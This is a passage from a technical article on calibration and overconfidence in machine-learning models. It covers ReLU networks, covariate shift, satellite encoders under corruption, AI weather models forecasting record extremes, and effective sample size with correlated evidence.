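The figures for diameters up to 12 centimetres may be well calibrated, because the plant had real fruit to fit them to. The last row is a pumpkin, and the classifier gives it about one chance in 120 billion of not being a grapefruit. Softmax makes the probabilities add up to 100%, so this figure means only that the diameter favours grapefruit over lemon. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one fitted number, doesn't fix this. Dividing by 2 would lower the figure for a 10-centimetre fruit from 95% to 82%, but the pumpkin would still get 99.9997%.

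*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the same thing happens in a large family of neural networks. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged. The proof has three steps.

1. Units of this kind divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within a region, each class score is a straight-line function of the input.
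2. Take almost any input and multiply all its values by a larger and larger number. A straight path that leaves one of these regions cannot re-enter it, so the path must eventually stay in a single region.
3. From then on every score changes at a constant rate. The class with the highest rate pulls ahead without limit, and its probability approaches 100%.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes within a region, a condition that ordinary training will almost always meet.

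A radial basis function network, by contrast, scores an input by its closeness to the training examples. Far from all of them, every score fades to zero and the probabilities approach an even split between the classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a proven remedy for ReLU networks, which is to add an extra class that comes to dominate the original ones as inputs move away from the training data.

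The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also ran experiments, in which they trained a network to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle. On its own test images it was right 91% of the time, with an average confidence of 95%. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, its average confidence fell only to 80%, which was still far too high.

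They then trained the network to give low confidence on images of random noise. Average confidence dropped to 26% on the house numbers, which looked very different from the original images, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. It stayed at 76% on a different collection of everyday objects, which looked similar to the originals.

### When calibration survives a shift

Two kinds of change can affect the fruit classifier. If a wholesaler starts sending only mid-sized fruit, the mix of diameters changes, but 95% of 10-centimetre fruit are still grapefruit. This is called covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. If a grower switches to a larger variety of lemon, that relation changes, and perhaps only 70% of 10-centimetre fruit are grapefruit. The diameters might look much the same as before, so the plant can be sure of detecting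 this change only by checking which fruit are actually grapefruit.

A model that gave the true probability for every input would stay calibrated under any covariate shift. Real models are at best calibrated on average across the inputs that get the same stated confidence, and a shift can change which inputs those are.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, turned this into an exact condition. Let S be the stated confidence and P(Y | X) the true probability of the outcome for input X. Under covariate shift, the outcome is as frequent at each stated confidence s as it was before if and only if

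E_old[P(Y | X) | S = s] = E_new[P(Y | X) | S = s]

The inputs that get a confidence of s must have the same average true probability in the new data as in the old. Dong and colleagues call this the expectation consistency condition. It is much weaker than requiring the inputs to have the same distribution in both.

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of rain on two kinds of day. It rains on 80% of those days when a front is approaching and on 60% of those with scattered showers. If the two kinds are equally common, the forecast is calibrated. It stays calibrated next season even if the 70% days become twice as frequent, as long as the mix stays even. But if showers make up nine in ten of those days, it rains on only 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 80% = 62% of them, and the model is overconfident. If fronts make up nine in ten, it rains on 78%, and the model is underconfident. Covariate shift alone therefore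 doesn't determine the direction of the error.

The condition preserves a model's calibration, whether good or bad. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a model predicts a probability of 75% for inputs of −1 and +1, but the true probability for both is 50%. The shift makes positive inputs more common and negative ones rarer. Outcomes given 75% happen half the time both before and after the shift, so the model remains equally overconfident.

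Their experiments also include a clear failure, which they measured with the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate the ECE, one sorts predictions into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of the group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. Dong and colleagues trained three networks on scanned handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The ECE was 0.62, 0.68 and 0.81. Gaps this large mean that most of the answers were both confident and wrong. Temperature scaling fitted on the handwritten digits barely helped (0.61, 0.68 and 0.77). Calibration with labelled house numbers reduced the error to about 0.01, so the networks could be calibrated on the new images, but only with answers that a user would not normally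 have.

Dong and colleagues instead trained the networks with an added penalty that grows with the difference between the two sides of their condition. The method needs unlabeled examples of the new inputs, and it cut the ECE to 0.22, 0.37 and 0.38. That is a large improvement, but the networks were still badly overconfident. One likely reason is that the method has to estimate the true probabilities in the condition with a second classifier, which learned from the old labels and may be wrong about unfamiliar inputs. The method also assumes that the relation between input and outcome has not changed.

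### Image and language models since 2019

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They also tested text classifiers on unfamiliar topics, and randomly replaced some of the input categories of a model that predicted clicks on advertisements.

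Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on clean images and under small shifts, but its calibration error rose sharply under larger ones. On the advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. The best method overall was an ensemble, which averaged the probabilities from ten networks trained separately from different random starting values. Their predictions tend to differ more on unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the average confidence. Five networks gave most of the benefit, while doubling the size of a single network gave none under medium or large shifts.

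Those networks are small and old by today's standards. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that larger models with more pretraining data tend to be both more accurate and better calibrated on shifted inputs. But newer models can still become overconfident during training. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed three models through training: an older image network, a newer transformer image model and Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In all three, the ECE reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

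This happens because the usual training objective rewards a higher probability for the correct label even when the model already has the right answer, so the scores keep moving apart. After full training, the older image network was right 94.6% of the time and had an ECE of 0.034. Xie and colleagues measured the rise on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, so a model may already be overconfident before any shift occurs. These measurements don't show how much overconfidence a shift would add.

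Dogah's own experiments examine a mismatch in the outcomes instead of the inputs. Developers usually fit temperature scaling to a single correct label for each case, but people often disagree about the label. In one dataset, 100 people judged whether one sentence followed from another in each example. Dogah compared the temperature fitted to single labels with the one that best matched the full range of human judgments. The second was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high across all nine tests, so models corrected in the usual way were still more certain than the human judgments justified. The largest model had only 340 million parameters, and Dogah does not extend the result to leading models.

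### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

Satellite imagery provides a more direct test of large pretrained models under shift. Geospatial foundation models learn from huge collections of satellite or aerial images, and users adapt them to tasks such as mapping land use. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 papers that introduced such models and found no measure of calibration in any of them.

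Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 encoders, which are models that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of each, which is the most common way to use these models. They then corrupted the test images from four datasets in three ways, each at five levels of severity. Simulated cloud and shadow covered from about 20% of the image to all of it. Sensor noise imitated a failing detector. Motion blur averaged each pixel with its neighbours over a width of 3 to 21 pixels.

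On clean images, the two main groups performed almost identically. The satellite encoders had an accuracy of 84.7% and an ECE of 0.034, and the photograph encoders had 83.9% and 0.038. Corruption reduced average accuracy as follows.

| Corruption | Clean images | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

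Some of this loss is unavoidable, because no model can identify a field hidden by cloud. The loss of calibration is a separate failure. Under the heaviest cloud, the ECE of the 16 encoders ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and nearly all the error was overconfidence. Motion blur harmed calibration much less, and 13 of the 16 encoders still had an ECE below 0.2 at severity 3.

Encoder rankings on clean images were a poor guide to rankings under cloud, especially for calibration. Lehmann and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Between clean images and cloud of severity 3, τ was 0.39 for accuracy and 0.07 for calibration. Picking the best-calibrated encoder on clean images would therefore have been little better than picking at random for calibration under cloud.

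The satellite encoders became more overconfident than the photograph encoders under every corruption and at every severity. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the cause is in the encoders' internal representations, the numbers that the classifier on top receives. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change in the overall arrangement, the representations of clean and corrupted images scored about 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for the photograph encoders. Corrupting a satellite image changed the classifier's input too little, so its confidence stayed high. In the pumpkin problem, by contrast, the model's scores grew as the input moved away from the training data.

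The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the two groups also differ in size, design and training method. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had a stable representation but was the least overconfident of all.

Lehmann and colleagues then tried three remedies on the classification tasks:

- **Temperature scaling.** They fitted the temperature on 400 clean images from each dataset. Under cloud of severity 3, the average ECE of the satellite encoders went from 0.400 to 0.403, and that of the photograph encoders from 0.241 to 0.251. The correction had no information about cloud, so it could not allow for it.
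- **An ensemble of five classifiers.** This helped somewhat at severity 3 but left most of the error. For one encoder, Prithvi, it lowered the ECE by 0.026 at severity 3 and raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. All five classifiers used the same frozen encoder and therefore the same representation. The networks of Ovadia and colleagues were separate throughout, which may be why their ensembles did better.
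- **A Gaussian-process head.** This replaces the simple classifier with one that considers many possible functions consistent with the training data, and so has a built-in measure of uncertainty. Under heavy cloud it cut overconfidence roughly in half at similar accuracy. On clean images, however, it tripled the ECE, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

A user who expects mostly clear images would therefore accept the drawbacks of the Gaussian-process head every day and benefit only occasionally. Discarding doubtful predictions would not solve the problem either. Dropping the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence raised the accuracy of the rest on clean images, but that gain shrank to about zero under severe corruption because wrong answers had confidence as high as right ones.

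The corruptions were artificial. Lehmann and colleagues also did not retrain the encoders, so full fine-tuning might give different results. The temperature-scaling result is still convincing because it matches what Ovadia and colleagues found seven years earlier with very different models.

### Weather models started from a different analysis

Most AI weather models have this kind of shift in their inputs every time they make a real forecast. They are trained on ERA5, but its preliminary version comes out about five days late and its final version two to three months late. A forecast for tomorrow therefore has to start from an operational analysis, which a forecasting centre produces in time for use.

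ERA5 and operational analyses estimate the state of the same atmosphere, but different systems produce them. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) lists the differences between ECMWF's own products. ERA5 comes from an older version of ECMWF's model with a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres, while the current operational analysis uses a newer version with a spacing of about 9 kilometres. ERA5 takes sea-surface temperature from an outside source, whereas the newer system updates the ocean together with the atmosphere. Analyses from other centres can differ more. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes differences in the average and variability of each quantity, the amount of fine detail, and the balance between variables such as wind and pressure.

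The mismatch can grow because the model uses its own output as its next input. A model that advances six hours at a time takes 40 steps to reach ten days. If each step enlarged the mismatch by 5%, it would end up about seven times as large. In practice the growth slows, because forecast errors cannot greatly exceed the weather's natural variability. At long lead times, even a forecast that starts from a perfect analysis has large errors, so the starting analysis matters less.

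In *Weather Bridge*, Xi, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse FuXi, an AI model trained on ERA5, performs when it starts from operational analyses instead. Each day from 1 January to 22 November 2025, they ran it from three such analyses: the American GFS, ECMWF's HRES and one from the China Meteorological Administration (CMA). They also built an adapter, a smaller network that adjusts an operational analysis to look more like ERA5 before FuXi receives it. They trained the adapter both to match ERA5 and to improve FuXi's next six-hour forecast, while leaving FuXi itself unchanged.

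| Starting analysis | Temperature error without adapter | Temperature error with adapter | Reduction in error across six variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFS | 3.31 °C | 1.78 °C | 31% to 46% |
| CMA | 2.50 °C | 1.84 °C | 4% to 26% |
| HRES | 1.64 °C | 1.63 °C | about 0% to 1% |

The temperature errors are averages over the ten days. The adapter helped most where the mismatch was largest and could do little for HRES, which already resembles ERA5, perhaps because ECMWF produces both. The adapter also worked with FengWu, another model trained on ERA5, which had not been used to train the adapter. On GFS inputs, it reduced FengWu's ten-day errors by 0.6% to 18%. Xi and colleagues scored all the forecasts against ERA5, so some of the improvement may be closer agreement with ERA5's own biases rather than with the actual weather.

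Seo and colleagues used real observations to adapt the starting state. They searched for a small change to an earlier state that made the AI model's short-range forecast fit the observations better. In 24 test cases from 2023, this removed much of the extra error that four AI models had when they started from analyses other than ERA5. The method used observations from up to six hours after the start of the forecast, so the tests show how much of the mismatch it can correct, but not how well it would work in a live forecast, when those later observations would not be available.

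The alternative is to fine-tune the forecast model itself by training it further on operational analyses, as ECMWF does for its own AI models. The fine-tuned model then depends on the new source. Schloer and colleagues built two versions of a model for forecasts several weeks ahead, one trained only on ERA5 and one fine-tuned on a mixture of ERA5 and operational analyses. When both started from ERA5, the fine-tuned version scored slightly worse, which they attribute to the reverse mismatch, between ERA5 inputs and a model fine-tuned partly on operational analyses. As with MOS, an upgrade to the operational system may require new training. ECMWF adapted its main AI model after such an upgrade in May 2026.

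Most of these results concern accuracy, and a less accurate forecast isn't necessarily overconfident. Suppose an ensemble's 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time when its typical error is 1.78 degrees. If a different starting analysis raises the error to 3.31 degrees and the spread stays the same, the ranges will contain the true value only about 62% of the time. If the spread grows in proportion to the error, the forecast is less useful but still calibrated.

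Xi and colleagues tested single forecasts without stated uncertainty, so their results cannot distinguish between these cases. Seo and colleagues tested one ensemble, which had ten members. Its CRPS was generally worse when it started from GFS than from ERA5, especially in the first few days, and their method removed much of the difference. But the CRPS, like the score Schloer and colleagues used, combines accuracy and calibration. Researchers would have to compare an ensemble's spread with its error separately for each starting analysis to find out whether changing the analysis makes the ensemble overconfident.

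## Record-breaking weather as a test

Record-breaking weather tests how AI models handle inputs unlike their training data. The United Kingdom first reached 40 °C in July 2022, so a model trained on earlier weather had no British example of such heat to learn from. Such a model could forecast too low a temperature, or it could assign the record a probability near zero. Only the second failure is overconfidence, and the best-known study of records could not test for it because the models it examined produce no probabilities.

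### A ceiling at the old record

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four are deterministic, meaning they give a single value for each place and time.

Zhang and colleagues found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month in each of 244,450 land grid cells outside Antarctica. They counted any value beyond those limits in the test years, 2018 and 2020, as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can produce many records because every cell counts separately at each time.

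For all weather combined, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The AI models also forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, while HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if their forecasts were capped near the most extreme value in the training data, a limit that physical equations don't have.

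HRES also performed best when Zhang and colleagues used versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather meant for operational use and scored every model against ECMWF's operational analysis. That version of GraphCast had been fine-tuned on data that included both test years, which should have helped it.

### Why an ideal forecast looks too low

Critics of the cap explanation give two reasons why a model could produce these errors without a cap. First, deterministic AI models usually learn by minimizing squared error. If the outcome has mean μ and variance σ², the expected squared error of a forecast m is σ² + (μ − m)², so the best forecast is the mean. Suppose tomorrow's high will be 30 °C if a front arrives before noon and 40 °C if it doesn't, with equal chances. The best forecast by this measure is 35 °C, even though that high will not occur.

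As with MOS, this averaging mutes extremes more at longer lead times. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) counted forecast wind records in 2020 on a coarser grid. FuXi forecast 1,096 records two days ahead but only 38 ten days ahead. HRES forecast 4,438 and 4,681 at the same lead times, while ERA5 contained 2,676.

The second reason is the choice of cases. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows that when evaluators look only at cases that turned out extreme, forecasters can do well by exaggerating, and an honest forecast looks too low.

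A small example proves the point. Take many days on which the best possible forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, at a place where the record is 40 °C. The record falls on 16% of these days. A forecast of 38 °C is right on average over all of them. If an evaluator keeps only the days above some threshold u, the average temperature on those days is

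E[Y | Y > u] = μ + σ φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (u − μ)/σ

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The added term is always positive, so the ideal forecast is too low on the selected days, whatever the threshold.

| Days kept | Average temperature | Apparent error of the ideal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 38.0 °C | 0 |
| Record broken | 41.1 °C | −3.1 °C |
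| Record broken by more than 1 °C | 41.9 °C | −3.9 °C |
| Record broken by more than 2 °C | 42.7 °C | −4.7 °C |
| Record broken by more than 3 °C | 43.6 °C | −5.6 °C |

This forecast has no cap, but its error still grows almost linearly with the margin, the pattern that Zhang and colleagues took as a sign of a cap. The argument doesn't depend on the normal distribution, because discarding the lower outcomes always raises the average of the rest.

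The next table compares the ideal forecast with two others on the same days. One adds 3 °C every time, and the other is a single run drawn at random from the correct distribution, like one member of a perfect ensemble.

| Forecast | Typical error, all days | Typical error, record days | Days with a forecast record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal mean (38 °C) | 2.0 °C | 3.2 °C | 0% |
| Exaggerated (41 °C) | 3.6 °C | 0.9 °C | 100% |
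| One random run | 2.8 °C | 3.8 °C | 16% |

The exaggerated forecast is the worst overall but by far the best on record days. The random run forecasts the right number of records, as HRES roughly did, while the mean forecasts none. Averaging and selection can therefore explain why the AI models forecast too few records and why their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken.

They do not fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records. In the example, the random run does worse than the mean even on record days, because its own scatter adds to the error. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, attribute the low errors of HRES on records to a single run not shrinking toward the mean. They found that HRES was above the mean of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of record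 cases, whereas a random member of a perfect ensemble would be above the mean only about half the time. HRES must therefore have had another advantage on those days, such as extra information, a tendency to run warmer than the ensemble, or errors shared with the analysis used to score it.

### A score that counts every case

The threshold-weighted CRPS concentrates on extremes without selecting cases by their outcome. For a record t, it is

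twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome will be z or lower, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y was z or lower and 0 otherwise. Unlike the ordinary CRPS, it adds up the Brier scores only for thresholds above the record. A forecast loses points for giving too little probability to a record that happens, and also for giving probability to one that doesn't. The score is proper because the threshold is fixed before the outcome is known. On the days in the example, the correct distribution has an average score of 0.15 °C. The same distribution moved up by 3 °C scores 0.59 °C, so exaggeration no longer pays.

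*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) applied this score to deterministic forecasts for 2020. The study first converted each model's forecasts into probabilities, with a method that assumes only that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. Like MOS, the conversion corrects forecasts that run consistently too low. GraphCast then beat HRES on monthly records for every variable, type of record and lead time in the study. Its muted forecasts still contained useful information about which days would break records.

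Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same outcomes they used for scoring, so their results show the forecasts' potential rather than the performance a user would get. The difference is severe for records, because on new data the conversion rules out any value above the highest outcome in the data used to fit it, giving it zero probability.

Biegert and colleagues also describe a follow-up study of 2022, co-authored by Zhang, in which every model started from the same analysis and was scored against it. HRES scored best when the evaluation included only observed records. Under the threshold-weighted score, it was still best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. The follow-up attributed the change in rankings mainly to miscalibration, not to differences in how well the models distinguished record days from other days.

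### AI ensembles and the records of 2022

Ensemble forecasts give probabilities, so they can show whether a model is confidently wrong about record-breaking weather. Two studies from October 2026 compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the records set in 2022.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of Google's GenCast. They used ERA5 records from 1979 to 2021 and lead times from two to ten days. At two days, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on temperature records, with threshold-weighted scores 18% to 34% better for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. At ten days, the advantage shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold.

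Wind records were harder for the AI models. Two days ahead, three of the models were 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Van Velthoven and colleagues then raised the threshold to two standard deviations beyond the old record, based on how much each month's local extremes vary from year to year. At this threshold, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble for wind ten days ahead, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better. For heat, the AI models' advantage two days ahead grew to 55–62%. However, only 28 observations in the year were that extreme, counting each grid cell and time separately, and neighbouring cells may belong to the same heatwave.

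Wessel and colleagues examined only heat, at lead times from 12 hours to five days and on a finer grid. They tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast (unrelated to ArchesWeatherGen). They also tested a post-processed version of the physics-based ensemble, because forecasting centres rarely issue raw output. The scores and ratios below are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last column covers all lead times.

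| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records | Records forecast per record observed | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | – | 0.68 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, post-processed | 14% | 1.39 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 1.05 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 1.03 | 9–17% |

The third column is the sum of the stated probabilities divided by the number of records that occurred. The raw physics-based ensemble gave records too little probability, and after post-processing it gave them too much. The last column covers only cases selected by outcome, so even an ideal ensemble would have a high miss rate there. That column is useful only for comparing the ensembles with one another.

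In the July 2022 heatwave, for example, the ensembles gave similar forecasts for London on 19 July when the day was four and a half days away. As it approached, the physics-based members clustered below the actual temperature, and all of them were too low at both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual value. For Brussels, the AI ensembles at first forecast too much heat but later corrected this.

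### How the reference data can reverse a ranking

All these scores depend on which estimate of past weather counts as the truth. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against the operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored the 2020 forecasts against both. The table gives typical errors in forecasts made two days ahead for the same set of heat records, identified in ERA5.

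| Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C |

HRES ranks worst of the four models against ERA5 and best against the operational analysis, although the forecasts and events are the same. If each model is scored against its own reference, HRES wins by 0.87 to 1.42. The reversal also appears when the comparison covers all temperatures, not just records.

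It also limits a check that Zhang and colleagues used to guard against the forecaster's dilemma. They compared HRES with the operational GraphCast only where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES was still better. Van Velthoven and colleagues made a similar comparison for heat with the ERA5-based GraphCast, and which model did better again depended on the reference. GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5 (1.07 °C versus 1.31 °C for HRES), but HRES did against the operational analysis (0.90 °C versus 1.09 °C for GraphCast).

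The finding for wind is more robust, because HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records regardless of which dataset defined the records or measured the errors. But that comparison still selects cases by their outcome. When both models in a comparison had forecast a wind record, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5.

The two datasets differ on which records occurred. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, with only 317,268 in common. The results in their table above use the operational analysis, on which both AI models had been fine-tuned. When scored against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. An older GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in 2020.

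Wessel and colleagues also tested the forecasts against observations from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% in forecasts three days ahead, which were for midnight GMT, and by 19% in forecasts three and a half days ahead, which were for noon. WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. This is the best evidence that the advantage for heat is real, because neither AI model trained directly on the station data. However, about half of the station records were still above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

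### Good scores with wrong probabilities

An ensemble can outperform another without being calibrated. In the study by Van Velthoven and colleagues, heat records made up only about one in a thousand cases, so a model could gain a lot by avoiding false alarms. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record occurred. When a record did occur, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than that of the physics-based ensemble. Avoiding false alarms takes skill, but it is a different skill from anticipating records. For the most extreme cold, however, all four AI ensembles did better on the records themselves.

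The stated probabilities were often wrong as well. For heat two standard deviations beyond the old record, the physics-based ensemble forecast 8.3 times as many events as ERA5 contained. U-Cast forecast 2.2 times as many as ERA5 contained, GenCast-mini 2.5 times, and ArchesWeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 about two-thirds. All four AI models beat the physics-based ensemble by a wide margin, partly because its probabilities were far off. For wind at the same threshold ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 forecast 5.3 times as many events as occurred and GenCast-mini 6.9 times as many.

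The physics-based ensemble thus forecast far too many extreme heat records in one study and too few records in the other. The studies used different thresholds, grids and reference data, so both results can be correct. Van Velthoven and colleagues suggest that thresholds taken from ERA5 may penalize the physics-based ensemble because its model has a slightly different climate.

Wessel and colleagues have the stronger evidence for calibration, since the AI ensembles in their study forecast close to the right number of heat records and gave reliable probabilities for how hot those records would be. But this result also depends on the reference, because the spread of the same ensembles was much too small when measured against ERA5. Asch and colleagues found that GenCast, a related model, was overconfident, most of all in extreme weather.

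A local record may still fall within the range of a model's training data. Wessel and colleagues defined records by the weather of 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 trained on data through 2021, so some of its "records" may have been less extreme than values in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records up to 2021. Even then, a temperature that is new to one place may appear in the training data for another. GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that similar storms in other regions may have made this possible. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the same event. A gray swan is a weather event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains no example.

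The two ensemble studies therefore refute the general claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond local records, at least for heat. The studies cover a single year and do not test rainfall or tropical cyclones. Researchers can test extrapolation more directly by removing extreme events from a model's training data and retraining it. Zhang and colleagues cite work on an AI model called FourCastNet, which forecast tropical cyclones substantially better when its training data included them.

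## Correlated evidence counted as independent

The 162,751 heat records of 2020 provide much less evidence than that many unrelated events would, because a single heatwave can set many of them. The same is true of any set of measurements, forecasts or opinions whose errors are correlated. Treating the errors as independent means assuming that they will largely cancel out, so the calculated confidence grows with every item added, even when the new items contribute little.

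### Effective sample size

Suppose there are n estimates of the same quantity. Each is right on average and has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

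The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Statisticians usually credit this formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same result for votes that are either right or wrong.

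If the correlation is positive, the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, however many estimates there are. The variance of their average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], so adding estimates shrinks the part divided by n but leaves the shared part, ρσ², unchanged.

| Correlation | 5 estimates | 50 estimates | 500 estimates | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 14.5 | 19.3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
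| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Fifty estimates with a correlation of 0.3 are as informative as about 3.2 independent ones. Someone who assumed independence would state a 90% range of 1.645σ/√50, or 0.23σ, on either side of the average. The typical error of the average is σ/√3.2, or 0.56σ, so the range contains the true value only about 32% of the time.

That calculation assumes that σ is known. In practice, people often estimate it from the scatter among the estimates, which makes the overconfidence worse. A shared error moves all the estimates together, so it doesn't appear in their scatter, whose variance is on average only (1 − ρ)σ². With fifty estimates and a correlation of 0.3, coverage then falls to about 27%. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the biases of twelve evaluators have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging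 cuts their random noise to 29% of one evaluator's but reduces their bias only as much as averaging 1.1 evaluators with independent biases would, so the panel looks far more consistent than any one member even though it is almost as biased.

In a time series, the correlation usually fades with distance. Suppose the departures of daily temperature from the seasonal normal have a correlation of r = 0.7 from one day to the next, 0.7² = 0.49 over two days, and so on. For a long series, the effective sample size is then approximately

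n_eff ≈ n (1 − r) / (1 + r)

A year of 365 days therefore gives about as much information about the long-run average as 64 independent days would. A 90% range for that average, calculated as if all 365 days were independent, would contain the true value about 51% of the time. Correlated outcomes reduce the effective sample size of a calibration test in the same way.

Days far apart are almost independent, so the effective sample size here keeps growing as new days are added. Ten years of data are worth about 640 independent days. Hourly readings from the same days would add little.

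### Models trained on correlated rows

A model trained on correlated data has the same problem with its parameters. Suppose an engineer fits the relation between forecast wind speed and power using 50 turbines over 100 hours, which makes 5,000 rows. All 50 rows for an hour contain the same wind forecast, and the turbines' errors within that hour have a correlation of 0.3. Each hour's 50 rows therefore carry about as much information about the slope as 3.2 independent rows would. If different hours are independent, all 5,000 rows are equivalent to about 320 independent rows.

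The estimated slope is still right on average. But ordinary regression treats the 5,000 rows as if they were independent, so the standard error it calculates is about a quarter of the correct value. A 90% range for the slope again contains the true value only about 32% of the time. If the engineer adds an irrelevant input that also has the same value for every turbine, such as the humidity at a distant airport, the 90% range for that input's slope will wrongly exclude zero about 68% of the time instead of 10%. The engineer may then keep the input and trust it.

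The size of the problem depends on the inputs as well as the errors. For groups of m rows, the true variance of the slope exceeds the stated variance by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1) ρₓ ρₑ

where ρₓ is the correlation of the input within a group and ρₑ is the correlation of the errors. In the example, ρₓ is 1. If each turbine had its own wind reading, unrelated to its neighbours' readings, ρₓ would be close to 0 and the stated variance would be about right.

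A Bayesian model that multiplies the likelihoods of all 5,000 rows makes the same mistake and understates the uncertainty in its parameters. This has little effect on predictions for a single turbine in a single hour, because the turbine's own noise is much larger than the uncertainty in the slope. The effect is larger for the whole farm's output, and if the model also assumes that the 50 turbines' errors are independent when it adds up their outputs, it will understate the typical error of the total by a factor of four.

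### Double counting in Bayesian updating

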